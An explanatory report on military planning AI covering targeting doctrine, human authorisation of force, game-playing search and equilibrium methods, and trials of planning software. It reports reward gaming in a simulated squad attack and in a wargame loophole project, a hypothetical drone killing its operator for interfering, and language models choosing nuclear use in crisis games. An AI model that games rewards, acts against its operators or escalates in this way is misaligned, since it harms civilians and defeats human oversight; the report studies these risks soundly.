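# Military planning AI: whether its adoption can be avoided, and how human authorisation of force works and fails

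## What planning software does in a military, and where a human says yes

Military planning software proposes the steps that forces should take to reach a goal. A staff officer gives the program a map, the positions of friendly units and whatever intelligence staff know about the enemy. The program returns a route, a ranked list of targets, a weapon for each target, or a complete candidate plan, which soldiers call a course of action. Some programs search through sequences of moves, some learn from simulated play, and some use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Military planning software developed partly from the programs that beat leading human players at Go, poker and StarCraft, which also use search and simulated play.

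One of the best-known systems in service is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what they could manage before they had the system, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

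The debate over such software is about whether anyone can avoid adopting it, and whether an authorisation step, a point at which a named human must decide before anyone uses force, can keep it safe. US commanders rely heavily on the authorisation step. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote Admiral Brad Cooper's promise from March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Project Ploughshares, a peace research group, rejects the idea that AI-run warfare is inevitable in *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*. It also asks whether operators have meaningful control when they approve the output of a neural network whose reasoning they can't follow. Authorisation would be one safeguard among several if militaries could still decline the software, but if they can't, much more depends on one officer's approval.

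### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, often called the kill chain, is the series of steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* describes a simple case, in which artillery fires at enemy artillery. A sensor detects the target, a fires cell (the staff who coordinate artillery and other strikes) validates it, a fire direction centre works out how to aim, and the guns shoot.

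Doctrine for larger operations is more elaborate. The last US edition open to the public, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the damage. The fifth phase, where units carry out their missions, contains a faster sequence meant above all for targets that turn up during the fighting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In plainer words, the steps are detect, identify, plan, approve, release and assess. The plainer list separates planning a strike from approving it, which the official "target" step combines. This separation is useful because software has taken on much more of the planning than of the approval.

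The original problem was detection, because US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than analysts could watch. Satellites made the problem worse. In 2022 the technology chief of one satellite company told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Computer-vision models now scan satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. People still decide where to point the sensors and what to look for.

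An object that software has boxed on a screen is only a possible target. To identify it, staff must establish what it is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay within reach. Software labels the object and analysts validate the label, which they have reason to do carefully. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, Probasco (2024) reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Once the target is identified, someone must also keep it in view, because staff will probably have to identify a vehicle again if it drops out of sight.

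Staff then plan the strike. They match weapons to the target, make sure no friendly forces are in the way, estimate the harm to civilians and write up the options. Maven's recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, in which a few mouse clicks turned an object into a detection, the detection moved into a workflow, and the software then proposed courses of action. Stanley said elsewhere that staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand. Other programs help plan whole operations rather than single strikes. One is COA-GPT, an experimental tool that the US Army was trying out in California in July 2026 (Army Research Laboratory, *Army data researchers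 reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026).

Approval is the step that authorises force. Operations staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may use force) and the list of things nobody may strike. A person with the authority to approve the strike then decides. In the version of Maven that Probasco studied, the software only carried the request along the chain of command during this step. The approving officer's decision builds on earlier ones, because the commander has already set priorities, stated how much risk is acceptable and delegated some authority. For targets that won't wait, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise making as many of the decisions as possible in advance.

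To release the weapon, someone sends an order to the unit that will fire, and the unit fires. Under the 2018 doctrine, a second group of people keeps checking the target's identity before and during the strike. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. It reports that parts of the company's software can run so that a human approves a target and the system makes the remaining connection from sensor to weapon. A unit that set it up this way would lose the second check, because approval would be the last human act before impact.

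The last step in the cycle is assessment, in which staff use new images or reports to judge whether the strike had the intended effect and whether to recommend another. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, sees a use for statistical models in estimating damage and for AI in nearly every earlier step.

These steps can overlap, and sometimes one machine carries out most of them. The 2018 doctrine already acknowledged that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons might go from finding a target to striking it with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process", so the shortened human step predates the current software. The software's most visible effect has been on the number of people involved. Probasco reports that in exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which many regard as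 the most efficient in US history, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison is between exercises with practice targets and a real war, and it covers efficiency but not how often the 20 people were right.

### Advising, assigning and selecting

Public argument about military AI often fails to distinguish between software that advises, software that assigns weapons to targets, and weapons that pick their own targets.

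Advisory software gives information to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the software's functions into describing (this vehicle is a missile launcher), predicting (it will move tonight) and recommending (strike it now). If the software mistakes a bus for a launcher, the mistake harms nobody until a person acts on it.

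Assigning software matches a set of weapons to a set of targets. It falls somewhere between the other two kinds, because the same pairing can be a suggestion on an officer's screen or an order to a drone, depending on what the military has connected the output to.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), and US policy use similar definitions. With such a weapon, a mistaken identification leads directly to a strike. The weapon need not contain any AI. Blanchard and Bruun point out that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons, and the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s. A recent example is Russia's V2U, a drone that circles until it finds a target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's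 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly complete the whole cycle from search to strike without an operator.

These boundaries are less clear in use than on paper. If an officer approves every recommendation without looking at it, advisory software becomes something close to a weapon that selects targets, even though its code hasn't changed. Blanchard and Bruun call such an officer a passive approver. A second think-tank paper, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, goes further and argues that governments should class some software as an autonomous weapon in its own right, because the US definition is based on whether a system selects and engages targets, regardless of what the system is made of. On this reading, a program that chooses targets and directs drones to them would qualify as much as the drones do.

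That reading seems right as far as the wording goes. It would not cover Maven as shown in public demonstrations, where a user picks the target and orders the strike, but it would cover the same software if someone removed that user.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human's role by its position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each engagement, a human on the loop watches and can stop it, and a human out of the loop does neither once the system is active. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the three categories in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons: semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous. The match is loose because the semi-autonomous category lets an operator choose a group of targets as well as a single one.

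In practice, the difference is that if nobody responds, a proposed action is blocked when a human is in the loop (consent mode) but goes ahead when a human is on the loop (veto mode).

A missile that steers itself to a target the pilot has picked counts as "in the loop", even though the pilot may have no further part in its flight. Even when a weapon is "out of the loop", a person has launched it and chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. Limits on those choices do much to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, and the ICRC warns of a trend towards loosening limits on where, and against what, militaries may use them.

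Nobody can tell from a weapon's hardware alone whether a human must approve each strike. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and by some measures the drone could run an entire mission alone. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on what it can do and partly on what people choose to let it do. Outsiders often cannot tell which choice a military made. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took this to mean that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

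The same terms now apply to planning software. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April and did not release. The revision describes current practice as human in the loop, where a person initiates actions, and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the present and the revision's phrase concerns the future.

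### An invented strike cell

This example and its numbers are invented. A strike cell is a small team that handles targets for a larger force. Its software proposes 60 engagements an hour, and 5% of the proposals are wrong because the object is mislabelled or the rules forbid striking it. Nothing marks which proposals are wrong. A human must approve each one before anyone fires. A full check takes three minutes and requires an officer to open the original images, confirm the location and look at who else is nearby.

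The error rate and the checking time are round numbers chosen for convenience, but the pace can be compared with real figures. At an exercise in Colorado, AI tools let a US Army division handle 15 targets in one hour, an official said in *Army Speeds AI Warfighting Push as US Troops are in Active Combat* (2026). Probasco reports that Army leaders want units using Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting the targets they dismiss as well as the ones they choose.

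## How game-playing and planning programs arrive at a plan

Software produces the proposals that reach an officer for approval, using one or more of three methods. A program can search ahead through possible moves, as AlphaGo did in the board game Go. It can work out how to randomise between options when it lacks full information about what the other side has, as Libratus did in poker. Or a large language model can draft a written plan, which other software then runs in a simulator.

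Militaries had computer help with planning before any of these programs existed. An AI researcher writing in The Conversation in 2019 recalled that AI scheduling tools helped US planners build up forces before the 1991 Gulf War. Unlike those tools, the newer methods are meant to account for an opponent who wants the plan to fail, so they need a model of the fighting that specifies what each side can do, what happens when they do it, and what counts as winning.

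### Tree search and self-play

Every move in Go or chess allows many replies, so the possible continuations form a tree far too large for any computer to search in full. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched as much of the tree as it could and scored the positions with formulas that human experts had helped to write. Instead of these formulas, DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks that learned from examples how to score positions. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one. Experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

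*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler successor, AlphaZero, which has a single network. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then runs many simulations from the current position. In each one, it follows moves it has already examined until it reaches a new position, adds that position to the tree, and has the network estimate its value. It then uses that estimate to update the average value of every move along the path.

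A selection rule decides which move each simulation follows. At every position along the way, the program picks the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move. The rest is an exploration bonus, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines using P, the probability the network gave the move; n, the number of times the search has tried it; N, the number of tries across all the moves from that position; and c, a constant that sets how much the program explores. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so the search tries a promising move early, but further visits depend on good results.

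In an invented position with two moves, and with c set to 1, the search has tried the first move 84 times, with an average value of 0.5, and the second 16 times, with an average of 0.4. The network gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first move scores 0.5 + 0.07 = 0.57 and the second 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64, so the next simulation tries the second move even though its average value is lower. If that average stays at 0.4, the search returns to the first move after seven more visits to the second. After the last simulation, the program plays the most visited move or picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the visits.

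The network learns through self-play, in which the program plays both sides of each game. AlphaZero started with an untrained network. After each game, training moved the network's value estimates towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the share of search visits each move had received. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guess, so training on them improves the network. A better network then improves the next search. Plaat adds that the opponent improves at the same pace, so the program works through easy problems before hard ones.

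AlphaGo began by learning from 160,000 games between expert players. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. It lost none of the 100 games in a match between them, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Self-play appeals to military planners because they have no large archive of comparable battles for a program to learn from. The program can generate its own examples, as long as there is a way to work out what follows from each move.

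Later programs relaxed some of these conditions. DeepMind's MuZero searches using a model of the game that it learned from experience, instead of the game's rules. AlphaStar, another DeepMind program, reached the top Grandmaster rank in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. StarCraft is closer to war than chess is, because it runs in real time and hides most of the map. But AlphaStar relied heavily on imitating nearly a million human games, and The Conversation reported that without them it lost to 19 out of 20 players on the game's server. In June 2026 Straka, Lisý and Schmid, in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reported superhuman play in a different real-time strategy game with hidden information. They trained their program by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, with no reward except for winning or losing, and it beat the two strongest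 human players 189–67 and 32–18. Their simulator runs more than 40 million frames a second on one processor.

### Plans made of odds

When both players can see the whole board, a program can look for the best move. When some information is hidden, the plan has to give the odds of choosing each move, because an opponent can exploit a predictable choice. A poker player who bets only on strong hands soon gives those hands away, and a convoy that always takes the safer road will find the enemy waiting there.

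Suppose a convoy must take road A or road B, and an enemy with a single ambush team waits on one of them. In this invented example, the convoy loses 10 if it is caught on road A, 4 if it is caught on road B, and nothing if it misses the ambush. If it takes road A with probability p, it loses 10p on average when the enemy waits on A and 4(1 − p) when the enemy waits on B. A clever enemy picks whichever is larger. The convoy does best by making the two equal, so 10p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 2/7 and an expected loss of 20/7, or about 2.86. Its average loss can't be higher than that even if the enemy knows the odds, provided the enemy doesn't know which road the convoy will take that day. If the convoy always took road B, it would lose 4 each time to an enemy who had noticed.

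Algebra is enough for the two-road case. For larger games, programs use regret matching, a procedure that the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. After each round, the program calculates how much better or worse each option would have done than the one it chose, and adds the difference to that option's running total, called its regret. In the next round, it picks among the options with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If no option has positive regret, it picks among all of them with equal probability.

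Both roads start with a regret of 0, so the convoy tosses a coin, takes road A, meets the ambush and loses 10. It would have lost nothing on road B, so the regret for B is now 10 and the regret for A is still 0. In the second round, it therefore takes road B for certain. The enemy has moved there, the convoy loses 4, and the regret for A rises to 4. In the third round, it takes road A with probability 4/(4 + 10), or 2/7.

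The program finds the right odds this quickly only because the example is tiny and the enemy happened to strike each road once. Normally the odds swing from round to round. But when one side's loss is the other side's gain and both sides use regret matching, their average odds over many rounds approach an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own odds. In 2007, researchers at the University of Alberta extended the procedure to games with many stages by keeping separate regrets for every decision a player might face. Poker programs developed from that work.

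### Libratus and its military contracts

Tuomas Sandholm and his student Noam Brown built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. It used a version of this procedure to prepare a strategy for a simplified form of poker, then worked out finer details during play. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days and 120,000 hands. Fortune (2019) explains that in a two-sided game a computer can always, in principle, calculate an optimal strategy by brute force. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables, where no such guarantee holds.

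Shortly after the match, Sandholm told Time magazine that the method might suit business negotiations, cybersecurity and military strategy, according to Digital Trends' *Can AI smart enough to play poker be weaponized without turning Terminator?*. In early 2018 he founded a company, Strategy Robot, to adapt his laboratory's game-playing technology for governments. That August it received a two-year contract with the US Army worth up to $10 million, in support of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon agency that brings in commercial technology. Simonite (2019) found the contract in public records and reported it in *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon*. In the same report, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*, Sandholm would not discuss particular projects but said the software could handle simulated decisions such as where to place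 military units. The company had at least one other government contract by then.

In an October 2020 university news item, Spice (2020) listed war gaming and the creation of courses of action among Strategy Robot's uses. A Carnegie Mellon University profile that December said the company "develops and fields" products for defence and intelligence. Sandholm says in the Alfred Kordelin Foundation's *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives* that he aims to give democratic nations the best tools for defence strategy. These sources establish that a poker laboratory's methods reached military customers, but they don't measure how good the resulting plans were.

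Earlier poker programs such as Libratus tracked every hand an opponent might hold, which is feasible in Texas hold'em because there are only 1,326. Stratego, a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that samples possible arrangements instead of tracking them all. A network trained on self-play generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program then plays out candidate moves against each one and raises the probability of choosing those that tend to do well.

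Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could study its habits between games, but it could not adapt to his. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) suggests that the system could someday help people choose strategies for military manoeuvres. The amount of hidden information is therefore a much weaker reason than it used to be to doubt that game-playing methods would help commanders.

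### Language models that draft and test

A program that has learned one game by self-play usually needs retraining when the map, the weapons or the aim changes. A language model can read an order in ordinary prose and draft a response to a situation it wasn't trained on. But its plan may read well and still require an aircraft to fire a missile it no longer has. Developers have therefore combined the model with checks and simulations.

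Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built one such system at Zhengzhou University in China and describe it in unusual detail in *IFPV*. It starts from a commander's written intent and a description of the battlefield. One software agent proposes several routes that avoid known threats. A second estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time. A third turns the best material into timed orders for every aircraft, such as when to fly to a point and when to fire. A conventional program then checks the orders against fixed rules on resources, timing and the logic of the actions, and sends any violation back for repair.

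The finished plan goes into a simulator, where bombers and their escorts attack a command centre behind air defences. A second language model directs the defence. Huang and colleagues had trained it on simulated battles to predict where the aircraft would go next. The attackers must stick to their plan, so the test measures the plan rather than their ability to improvise. The software runs the battle many times with different random outcomes.

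Drafting in stages helped. Against a basic opponent, the staged system's plans succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 72% when a language model wrote the whole plan at once. Against the predicting opponent, the staged system averaged 61% across an easy and a difficult scenario, while plans from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 49% and those from Qwen3-Max-Thinking, another general model, averaged less than 3%.

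The success rates also depended heavily on the defender's prediction model. The same plan succeeded 62% of the time when the defender had no such model and 90% when the defender had one trained in the standard way, perhaps because decoys misled the defender. When Huang and colleagues retrained the model to concentrate on the most valuable aircraft, the plan's success rate fell to 53%. If an officer saw only "90% chance of success" on a screen, that figure would reflect the assumed enemy as much as the plan.

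Human experts and a language model also ranked seven plans without running them. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's, except that they swapped the top two. The language model ranked one plan fourth that the experts and the simulator both ranked sixth. Seven plans is a very small test, but the result gives some reason to run a plan before trusting a language model's opinion of it, and to ask an experienced person too.

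Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, measured how a more thorough enemy affects a plan's win rate. Their benchmark fixes one side's course of action in each of 50 made-up scenarios and lets the other side reply. The fixed plans won 92% of the time when the enemy made a single random reply, and 82% when it drew eight random replies and used the best. The programs picked their actions at random and no language model took part, so the result is useful for deciding how to test plans but doesn't measure how well any current planner writes them.

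Governments are pursuing the same combination. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype that joins language models to simulations and wargames to plan campaigns in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025). In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026), two of whom work for the defence ministry and the state defence research agency, propose a South Korean design in which a language model interprets the operational plan and wargames compare the options. They warn that a plan may fail if staff misjudge what the enemy is likely to do, however well the later steps work, and that secrecy makes it hard to know how mature any country's system is. But the US Air Force has run trials of planning software, which the next section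 covers.

### From the game to the battlefield

Some of this carries over to war quite well. A commander gains from considering the enemy's best reply, and from being unpredictable, even without written rules. A computer can also try far more variations than a staff can work through on a map in an afternoon. But Sokota and colleagues say only that their result brings practical AI within reach for problems that have "fast, accurate simulators". Stratego's simulator is exact because the rules of the game are all there is to simulate, but any simulator that people write for war will be wrong in places.

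Even a simulator of a very small battle can leave out a lot. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026), of the US Military Academy, describes a tool he is building to help junior leaders plan an attack by about ten soldiers on a similar number in a village. His simulator has realistic terrain and weapons, but its soldiers can't send someone ahead to scout, use a drone, call for artillery or take cover inside a building. It can still estimate how long a march will take or where shooting is likely to start, which Corbett thinks is useful, but it is a poor test of a plan that depends on clearing houses.

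The same experiment shows how training can go wrong without a clear score. Go has a winner, but Corbett had to invent a points system for an attack: 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, smaller amounts for each enemy killed, penalties for losses, and 0.002 points for every decision that brought the soldiers closer to the enemy. After nearly four hours of training, the program's average score had settled at 7.75 points, although it had not killed any enemy soldiers. Corbett thinks it settled too early on a mediocre approach. The points system may have encouraged this, since an attempt could last 5,000 steps and the reward for getting closer could in principle add up to 10 points, twice the reward for destroying the squad.

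Corbett tried four variations. The program killed enemies in only one of them, an average of one per attempt. That variation had one of the lowest scores, though it also left out some of the rewards. He now doubts that pure trial and error will work in the few hours a small unit has for planning. He proposes starting the program from the human leader's own plan, but has not tested this.

A strong program can also learn to exploit faults in its simulator. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a project called Gamebreaker, in which the contractor Northrop Grumman used AI to upset the balance of a commercial wargame. According to DefenseMirror's *Northrop Grumman gets DARPA Contract to Apply AI to Military Strategy Games*, the head of the company that publishes the game wondered whether the AI would find loopholes or strategies that work in the real world. A loophole and a realistic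 strategy look the same within the game because both win. In a more mundane case, Vidra and colleagues discovered that one of their scenario settings, which should have changed the plans, did nothing. They noticed only because a test of its effect gave exactly zero.

Even a sound method gives bad advice when someone enters a bad number. Suppose the convoy's planners have underestimated the loss from being caught on road B, which is really 10, the same as on road A. The software still sends the convoy down road B five times in seven, which is the right answer for the figures entered. An enemy who knows the true loss waits there every time, so the expected loss is 5/7 × 10, or about 7.1. Choosing the road by tossing a coin would have reduced it to 5.

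A plan can also fail when the enemy does something the model doesn't allow. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, but only within the rules of Stratego. A real enemy might bring a second ambush team. With both roads covered, a convoy following the 2/7 plan loses about 5.7 on average, while one that always took road B would lose 4, so the randomising that protected the convoy in the original problem now increases its losses. Even a program that plays well within the model can still be beaten there. Plaat describes research on adversarial policies, opponents trained to beat one particular program, which have succeeded in simulated contests between robots.

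Planners can allow for some of this. If they think the loss from being caught on road B could be anywhere from 4 to 10, choosing each road with equal probability guarantees an expected loss of no more than 5 across that range. However, if the original estimate of 4 was right, the convoy risks an expected loss of 5 when it could have limited this to 2.86. Whether to take this precaution depends on how far the planners trust the original estimate, which an officer with local knowledge may be better placed to judge than the software. But the officer can't judge the estimate if the software only gives an instruction to take road B.

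## What trials of military planning software have measured

Much of the public evidence on how planning software compares with trained staff comes from three experiments that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), as the Air Force called them, programmers from industry and the military built tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The scenarios were simulated and unclassified, so companies and allied officers could take part. The Air Force designed the scenarios, scored the results and announced them through its own public affairs staff, although officers added important qualifications when reporters questioned them.

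### Three experiments in Las Vegas

DASH-1, in April, covered an early decision about which actions, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying, are possible, permissible and desirable when something appears. Four companies and one military team wrote the software. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one combat scenario unaided, then another with the software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

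Everyone did the unaided run first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The second scenario was similar but not identical, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. That difference limits the effect of practice but doesn't remove it. Practice alone is unlikely to make a staff seven times faster within two weeks.

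DASH-2, held that summer, dealt with choosing a weapon for a target that staff had already identified. Seven teams of programmers watched crews do the job without help, then had two weeks to write software for it. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Henley says the software was about as accurate as people, but also mentions a case where only 70% of the recommendations were valid. One change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

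Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiments, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action and the staff about 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a plan that relied on a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An officer who didn't know that sensor's limits could easily approve the plan.

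His account and Henley's can both be true if the staff made as many mistakes as the software. But the software's extra plans also take time to check. At three minutes per plan, the figure from the invented strike cell, an officer would need half an hour to check all ten, nearly twice as long as the staff took to write three.

DASH-3, in September, required complete courses of action for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Seven software teams took part again, along with American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that the software could generate plans in under a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard.

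### Why people scored 48%

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained much of the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the staff's normal training and pressed them to solve several within an hour. Most of the staff knew air operations best, and one, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The staff also couldn't use their usual classified networks and data.

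Staff and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included tables of how well each missile and jammer works. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best software retained all of it. The company behind the 97% tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing and converted the written guidance beforehand so that its program could use them.

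DASH-3 is therefore good evidence that software can apply many new facts faster and more reliably than people who have just read them. It is weaker evidence about an experienced staff planning a familiar kind of strike, because the Air Force published no score for that case.

The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% is for people in general. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the other tools' scores or the best human team's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven tools are equally good and each produces a viable plan 90% of the time. If evaluators score 30 plans from each, the highest scorer will get about 29 out of 30 on average, or 97%, through luck. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but it is a reason to expect the winner to do somewhat worse next time.

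The experiment also left out much of what had gone wrong in DASH-2, where the tools had recommended infrared weapons on cloudy days. The simulation couldn't fully represent the weather, so people announced its effects, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A high score under those conditions is little evidence that the tools had stopped making that mistake.

The 97% score covers the tool's own proposals, before any officer has improved them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the staff a starting point. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

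The Air Force has since joined the steps together, at an event in May 2026 where teams combined tools from all three experiments. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports one captain's estimate that his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one. It gives no figure for how many of the plans were valid.

### Dogfights, simulated and real

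DARPA had arranged a more direct contest between software and a person in 2020. In its AlphaDogfight Trials, a program from Heron Systems flew an F-16 against an experienced F-16 pilot in a virtual-reality simulator. The program won five dogfights in a row, according to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. The trials tested flying and shooting with one aircraft on each side, so they have little bearing on whether software can plan an air campaign.

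In April 2024, DARPA announced that AI software had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over but did not need to, and officials did not disclose who won. The War Zone reports that in earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants for fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

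In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a simulation in which a drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. The account was much discussed, but he later explained that it was a thought experiment and that nobody had run the simulation. He still called the outcome plausible.

### Language models in crisis games

A feasible plan can still start a larger war. Researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises to see how much force the models choose.

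Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested five off-the-shelf models in an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight software agents each played a country over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict, according to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races tended to develop, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

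Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in a game about nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at once, each announcing an intention and choosing an action that didn't have to match it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

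At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 AI war games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. Claude Sonnet 4 used them in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and the other two were accidents caused by the simulation, which was designed to occasionally replace a player's action with a more extreme one. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

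GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Still, a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have judged GPT-5.2 the safest of the three models.

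Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, where they asked models single multiple-choice questions. Eight models answered questions based on 76 escalation scenarios, and the country making the decision varied. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use alone in under 2%.

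Payne's results differ partly because he counted games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model that used a nuclear weapon on 2% of turns, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 28% of games of that length. The rest of the difference may come from facing an opponent that also escalates, and from scenarios in which backing down means losing.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often changed their answers when a question was repeated. This is the more practical finding for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser, and an officer who asks only once can't see the variation. The researchers put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

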